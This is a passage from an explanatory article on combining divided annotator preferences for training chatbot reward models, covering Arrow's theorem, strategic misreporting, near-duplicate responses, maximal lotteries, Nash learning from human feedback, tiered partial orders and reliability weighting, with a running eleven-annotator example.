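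Majority labels can be sensible when the responses have a correct order and most annotators are right about each pair. A narrow majority then means that the comparison was hard, but the label is usually still correct. If the votes reflect different tastes, however, a label based on a 6 to 5 vote leaves out the preferences of five people, and the language model will learn to produce the majority's choice as if the vote had been unanimous.

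One alternative is to train on the share of votes, such as 6/11, which gives the same best fit as training on every vote. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses these "soft labels" and compares them with majority labels on datasets including MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

Keeping the individual votes may not be enough. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reward models predicted similar score differences for pairs that divided the annotators and pairs on which they agreed, even when trained on every annotator's label. In theory, divided votes should have produced smaller differences.

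A response that everyone finds acceptable can also get the same single score as one that half the annotators love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore train a model that predicts a range of possible scores for each response. They tested it on data collected under two sets of instructions, one telling annotators to prefer helpful responses and the other to prefer responses that didn't comply with harmful requests. The model's predictions were more uncertain where the two aims conflicted. When prompts were designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, penalising responses with uncertain scores made the reward model much less likely to score harmful responses above safe ones.

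## Does any rule remove the conflict, and what can be kept when none does?

No rule can turn every profile into a complete ranking and also meet a few conditions that most people would expect of a fair rule. Developers can choose which condition to give up or stop asking for a single complete ranking.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved this result in 1950. It covers rules that combine annotators' rankings of three or more responses into one ranking, which may contain ties. No such rule meets all four of these conditions:

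- The rule returns a ranking for every possible profile, however divided the annotators are.
- If every annotator ranks A above B, the result does too (unanimity).
- The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each annotator orders A and B, and not on where they put C (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- No annotator is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail whatever the others submit.

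Borda's method fails the independence condition. In the running example (five ABC, four BCA and two CAB), it puts B above A by one point. If every annotator moved C to last place without changing their order of A and B, seven would submit ABC and four BAC, and A would lead B by 18 points to 15. A would also win if C were deleted from the list, although strictly the condition concerns moving C rather than deleting it.

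Deciding each pair by majority does satisfy independence, but in this profile it produces a cycle instead of a ranking.

The proof of the theorem uses the same kind of profile. Call a group decisive if the result puts one response above another whenever all the group's members do. Unanimity makes the whole panel decisive. Now suppose that the seven annotators who prefer A to B (five ABC and two CAB) are also decisive, so the result puts A above B. There are two places for C:

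- If C is below A, the five ABC annotators have prevailed on that pair against the other six.
- If C is level with A or higher, it is also above B, and the two CAB annotators have prevailed on that pair against the other nine.

By independence, the group that prevailed would prevail whenever the votes on that pair split the same way, and a further step using unanimity shows that it decides every pair. Any decisive group of two or more annotators therefore contains a smaller decisive group, and repeating the argument leads to a single annotator who decides every pair.

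The theorem doesn't show how often a rule fails, and Arrow said most systems don't work badly all the time. If the rankings are single-peaked and the number of annotators is odd, majority voting meets the other three conditions. Using one annotator per prompt, as OpenAI mostly did for InstructGPT, also avoids the conflict, but only by making that person a dictator in Arrow's sense.

Another way to avoid the conflict is to collect ratings, because the theorem applies only to rules that use the order of responses. Ratings help only if annotators use the scale in a similar way, and ordinary comparisons can't replace them. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that no method can reliably recover a population's average scores from pooled comparisons, even with two annotators, two responses and unlimited data. Suppose the two annotators together choose A over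 B 75% of the time. Each might score A about 1.1 points higher than B on the Bradley–Terry scale, or one might be almost indifferent while the other scores A 10 or 100 points higher. The pooled comparisons would be practically the same in each case.

### Gaining by misreporting

Annotators can sometimes gain by submitting false rankings, as in the earlier example with fitted scores, and Arrow's conditions don't account for this. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) calls a rule strategyproof if no annotator can bring the result closer to their true ranking, as measured by Kendall tau distance, by submitting a false one.

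In Lederer's example, five annotators submit ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB. Kemeny's method returns DABC, which differs from the fourth annotator's ranking, BCDA, on four of the six pairs. If that annotator submits CBDA instead, the result becomes CDAB, which differs from their true ranking on only three pairs. By pretending to prefer C to B, the annotator loses that pair but gets C above both A and D.

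The main theorem shows that changing the method won't solve this. No rule that treats all annotators alike and respects unanimity is strategyproof if there are

- at least five responses and an even number of annotators, or
- four responses and a number of annotators divisible by four.

Lederer translated the conditions into a logical formula and used a computer to show that no rule satisfies it in the smallest cases. An inductive argument extends the result to larger cases, and a separate program checked the proof.

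The theorem's limits matter for annotation because many panels have an odd number of members. With four responses and three or five annotators, a computer search found rules that meet all the conditions. However, these rules can't always follow the pairwise majorities when those form a complete order, because with four responses that requirement conflicts with strategyproofness on any panel of three or more. With three responses or fewer, Kemeny's method is strategyproof if it breaks ties suitably.

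Lederer also measures how much an annotator can gain by misreporting. The measure is the number of pairs in the result that match the annotator's true ranking after misreporting, divided by the number that match after honest reporting. In the example, this ratio is 3/2. For nine responses, the largest possible ratio under Kemeny's method is between 27 and 36. Under Borda's method, the ratio has no upper limit, because misreporting can sometimes raise the number of matching pairs from zero to one.

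Ordering responses by the worst position any annotator gives them lowers the limit to 7 for nine responses. But it lets one hostile or careless annotator push any response down, which seems a serious drawback for most annotation projects.

These are worst cases. To gain from misreporting, an annotator has to know roughly what the others will submit, and a contractor paid per task may not care about the result. The risk is more serious when annotators represent groups with a stake in how a chatbot answers, or when they can coordinate.

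### Near-duplicate responses

A developer can also change the result without any annotator's help by adding near-copies of a response, which can change the order under Borda's method and in fitted scores, as shown earlier. Voting theorists call these copies clones, and a rule is independent of clones if adding them doesn't change the winner.

Procaccia and colleagues define a stricter test for reward models. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, adding it should barely change any response's score, even when there is enough data to know every pairwise preference exactly. They prove that standard fitting fails this test, while the weighted version described earlier passes if each annotator always gives similar responses similar scores.

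For example, suppose every possible response is a point in a square with sides of length 1, and annotators judge the responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Each response's weight is the share of the square closest to it, so the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The copy and the original split the remaining 0.42.

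The researchers tested this on the prompt "Describe Paris". They used GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard fitting gave descriptions of romance the highest average score, but descriptions of art came first after they added near-copies. The weighted version gave roughly the same scores with and without the near-copies.

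The test shows that the problem can occur, but Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how often. Answers to such a plain prompt may not usually divide so sharply by topic. The similarity measure can also mislead, because two answers with nearly the same wording can differ in the one fact that matters.

### A lottery over responses

If no response beats all the others, a rule can assign each one a probability and choose one at random. A maximal lottery sets the probabilities so that no fixed response beats the lottery on average in a pairwise vote. The mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965.

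In the running example, A beats B by a margin of 3 votes (7 to 4), B beats C by 7 (9 to 2) and C beats A by 1 (6 to 5). Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. Against A, the lottery's average margin is c − 3b, because C beats A by 1 and B loses to A by 3. Against B it is 3a − 7c, and against C it is 7b − a. None of these can be negative, so

c ≥ 3b, 3a ≥ 7c and 7b ≥ a.

The first two conditions imply that a is at least 7b, and the third that it is at most 7b. So a = 7b and c = 3b. Since the probabilities add up to 1, A gets 7/11, B gets 1/11 and C gets 3/11.

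| Fixed response | Lottery's average margin against it |
|---|---|
| A | 3/11 × 1 − 1/11 × 3 = 0 |
| B | 7/11 × 3 − 3/11 × 7 = 0 |
| C | 1/11 × 7 − 7/11 × 1 = 0 |

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, argue that developers should train language models towards such lotteries. When there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. For the earlier panel of nine annotators (five ABC and four BCA), the Condorcet winner is A, although B has the highest fitted score.

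Near-copies don't change the lottery either. If every annotator ranks a new response D directly below C, D gets a probability of zero and the other three keep theirs.

According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, maximal lotteries are the only rule of this kind that meets the main conditions of Arrow's theorem, once those conditions are restated for lotteries. Under the restated independence condition, which of two lotteries the annotators favour on average depends only on the responses in those lotteries. Deleting a response can still change the probabilities of the others. In the running example, deleting C would raise A's probability from 7/11 to 1.

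#### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, is a way to train a language model towards a maximal lottery. It works in two steps:

1. Train a preference model that takes two responses together and predicts how likely a person is to prefer one to the other. It doesn't give each response its own score, so it can represent a cycle.
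2. Train the language model so that people would prefer its responses at least half the time to those of any rival model. This is the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two models compete to write the preferred response, meaning that neither could do better by changing its behaviour.

A language model assigns a probability to every response it might write, and these probabilities serve as the lottery. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning and several variants approximate a maximal lottery. They also point out that in a perfectly balanced cycle, standard training gives all the responses equal scores in theory, but small accidents of training will favour one. The model may then write that response most of the time for no good reason.

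#### The objection to answering at random

A lottery is hard to defend when the question has a right answer. In the Mallows model with φ = 1/3, A has an 87% chance of being the best response given the running profile, B has 13% and C has 0.1%. The lottery would still choose C 27% of the time. It would choose the best response 57% of the time, compared with 87% for always choosing A.

The lottery isn't an obvious compromise between tastes either. In the example of the grieving user, it would give the religious reply (A) 64% of the time, the secular reply (C) 27% and the mixed reply (B) only 9%. On average, about four of the 11 annotators would see their last choice, compared with two if the chatbot always gave the mixed reply. The lottery's odds depend only on which response wins each pairwise vote and by how much, so a response gets no credit for being nearly everyone's first or second choice.

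A lottery suits chatbots because they already vary their answers. It also keeps one group from getting its way with every user, which matters more for a question that thousands of people ask than for a decision that someone makes once.

### A set of acceptable responses

Another option is to ask annotators which responses they would accept and keep every response that enough of them accept. A developer could then train the model to prefer any kept response to any other, without ranking the kept responses against each other. This suits open-ended prompts with several good answers, and the Hidden Consensus study in Malaysia found that participants often accepted more than one response.

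If annotators judge each response against their own fixed standard, adding or removing C doesn't change the number who accept A or B. Approval voting therefore avoids the problem that Borda's method has with C. In practice, though, an annotator who has just read an excellent answer may become less willing to accept an ordinary one.

Rankings don't show which responses an annotator would approve. If each of the 11 annotators in the running example accepted their top two responses, A would have 7 approvals, B 9 and C 6, so all three would have majority support. If each accepted only their first choice, none would. Developers therefore have to ask annotators separately which responses they accept, and the answers depend on how strict each annotator is.

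A set can also be too large to be useful. If annotators accept nearly everything, the model learns little beyond avoiding the worst responses.

### Leaving disputed pairs unranked

A partial order ranks some pairs of responses and leaves others unranked. *Representing and Aggregating Conflicting Beliefs* argues that requiring a group to order every pair is too restrictive, because conflict within a group is different from indifference. If half the annotators strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B, calling the two equal would misdescribe everyone's opinion.

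Kadekodi, McTavish and Ustun (2025), in *Selective Preference Aggregation*, sort responses into tiers and compare only responses in different tiers. The developer chooses τ, the largest share of annotators that any comparison may overrule, which must be below one half. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw an arrow from one response to another if more than a share τ of the annotators consider the first at least as good as the second.
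2. Put responses in the same tier if the arrows lead from each to the other, directly or through other responses.
3. Order the tiers by following the remaining arrows.

At τ = 0, the tiers include only comparisons that nobody disagrees with. Raising τ allows more comparisons but also overrules more people. The method finds the tiers that compare the most pairs within the limit.

If A ranks above B, adding another response may merge their tiers, but it can never put B above A.

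A complete ranking of real data can exaggerate how much people agree. Kadekodi and colleagues found that 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi produced a complete order only when τ reached 0.48, so some comparisons overruled almost half of the people. This was the only one of their five datasets with a complete order that never overruled a majority on a pair.

The tiers were also stable. When the researchers randomly removed 10% of the preferences from five rankings of 20 American law schools, an average of 1.6% of Borda's comparisons and 29.5% of Kemeny's reversed, but none of the comparisons between tiers did. This is partly because tiers rank fewer pairs. In a dataset of 175 computer science departments, even the most detailed tiers left 95.5% of pairs unranked.

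In the running example, this approach puts all three responses in one tier for every allowed value of τ, discarding the preference of nine of the 11 annotators for B over C. If B were in a higher tier than C, A would have to be either above C, overruling the six annotators who prefer C to A, or below B, overruling the seven who prefer A to B. *BlitzRank (2026)*, a ranking system that also puts all members of a cycle in one tier, would give the same result for these majorities.

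*The Strong Maximum Circulation Algorithm (2023)* removes individual votes instead of whole verdicts. It treats votes that form cycles as ties and removes as many as it can, always taking equal numbers of wins and losses from each response. It removes 27 of the 33 pairwise votes in the running profile, leaving two for A over C and four for B over C. The result puts A and B above C but doesn't rank A against B. It keeps more than the tiers do, but it puts A above C even though a 6 to 5 majority prefers C.

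A developer could train only on the pairs that a partial order ranks. The chatbot will still have to answer prompts on which people disagree, and its behaviour there will depend on its earlier training and on what it learned from other prompts. Missing data can leave even fewer pairs to train on. Kadekodi and colleagues treat missing preferences as ties to be safe, and they acknowledge that all the responses may end up in one tier when each person judges only a few.

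### Separate results for groups or individuals

A chatbot could give different answers to people who want different things. Dividing the example panel by ranking produces three groups whose members agree completely, which removes the cycle, but only because the groups are defined by the rankings themselves. A developer would more likely group people by country, religion or age, and people within these groups also disagree, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues found for countries.

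Separate results also require more data, because each group needs about 460 annotators to confirm a narrow majority, by the earlier estimate. Three groups would need almost 1,400. The chatbot then has to identify each user's group, and asking or guessing someone's religion may be worse than giving them an imperfect answer.

Developers can avoid fixed groups by modeling each annotator separately, using the person's past judgments to predict how they would rank new responses. This requires many judgments from each person and a record of who made each one, and standard training data often have neither. For a new user, the developer still has to work out which annotators the user resembles. *Adaptive Preference Aggregation (2025)* proposes a method that adapts the combined preference to the user's context instead of applying one result to everybody.

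Some decisions can't vary by user. If annotators disagree about whether a chatbot should help with a dangerous request, giving each person the answer they prefer would defeat the purpose of having a rule.

### Matching the method to the cause

If annotators disagree because of errors, the aim is to estimate the right answer, and giving everyone equal weight may waste information. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, study votes on questions with K possible answers, of which one is correct. If a voter is right with probability x, and voters err independently, the best weight for that voter is

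log((K − 1)x/(1 − x)).

When there are only two possible answers, this weight is the same as the one Young's argument gives for pairwise votes. If all voters are equally accurate and better than chance, the weights are equal and the most common answer is the best choice. This result doesn't apply to complete rankings, because the model treats all wrong answers as equally likely, while annotators usually misorder one pair much more often than they reverse the whole ranking.

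Developers rarely know how accurate each annotator is, but they can estimate it. *STABLEVAL* describes a method for graded labels such as incorrect, partly correct and correct. The method starts with the majority labels, estimates how often each annotator gives each label to responses at each level, and uses those estimates to revise the labels. It repeats this until the estimates stop changing, then scores each response using the probability of each level instead of choosing one label.

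The method helps most when annotators often disagree and there is plenty of data. On MT-Bench, where annotators were unanimous about only 16.6% of responses, it ranked six chatbots more consistently than majority voting when the researchers left out some annotators. On a dataset with 78.4% unanimity, both methods gave the same ranking. On a small medical dataset, majority voting was slightly more stable. The method assumes that annotators err independently, so it can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

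Weighting annotators by reliability is risky if they disagree about taste. In the running example, the two CAB annotators agree least with the rest of the panel, so a method that estimates reliability from agreement would probably give them the least weight. If their weight were zero, the cycle would disappear and ABC would have a majority of five to four. The result would look like a consensus, but only because the method had treated two people's preferences as mistakes. *STABLEVAL* warns that such models could obscure real minority views.

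Before choosing a method, a developer should therefore check which prompts people disagree on for reasons other than error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed ways to identify these prompts so that developers can limit their influence on training and evaluation. Repeating some items and asking annotators for their reasons would also help.

If the differences are real, a developer has to choose a compromise, and can at least state who loses by it. For the three replies to the grieving user, the choices are:

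| What the chatbot does | Annotators who get their first choice | Second choice | Last choice | Most who agree on a better reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A, the religious reply | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 (prefer C) |
| Always gives B, the mixed reply | 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 (prefer A) |
| Always gives C, the secular reply | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 (prefer B) |
| Draws from the maximal lottery | 4.1 on average | 2.8 | 4.1 | 5.5 on average |
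| Gives each group its own favourite | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C is hard to justify as the reply for everyone, since nine annotators prefer B. B suits someone who mainly wants to avoid giving people their last choice, and A suits someone who wants a fixed reply that overrules the smallest majority. Giving each group its favourite looks best in the table, but it works only if the chatbot can identify which group a user belongs to.

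The same choice arises in training, where the loss function determines which compromise the model learns. *Differential Voting (2026)* constructs loss functions whose best solutions match different voting rules, including Copeland's and Kemeny's. A developer who uses one of these loss functions still has to overrule some annotators, but can say in advance which rule will determine who is overruled.
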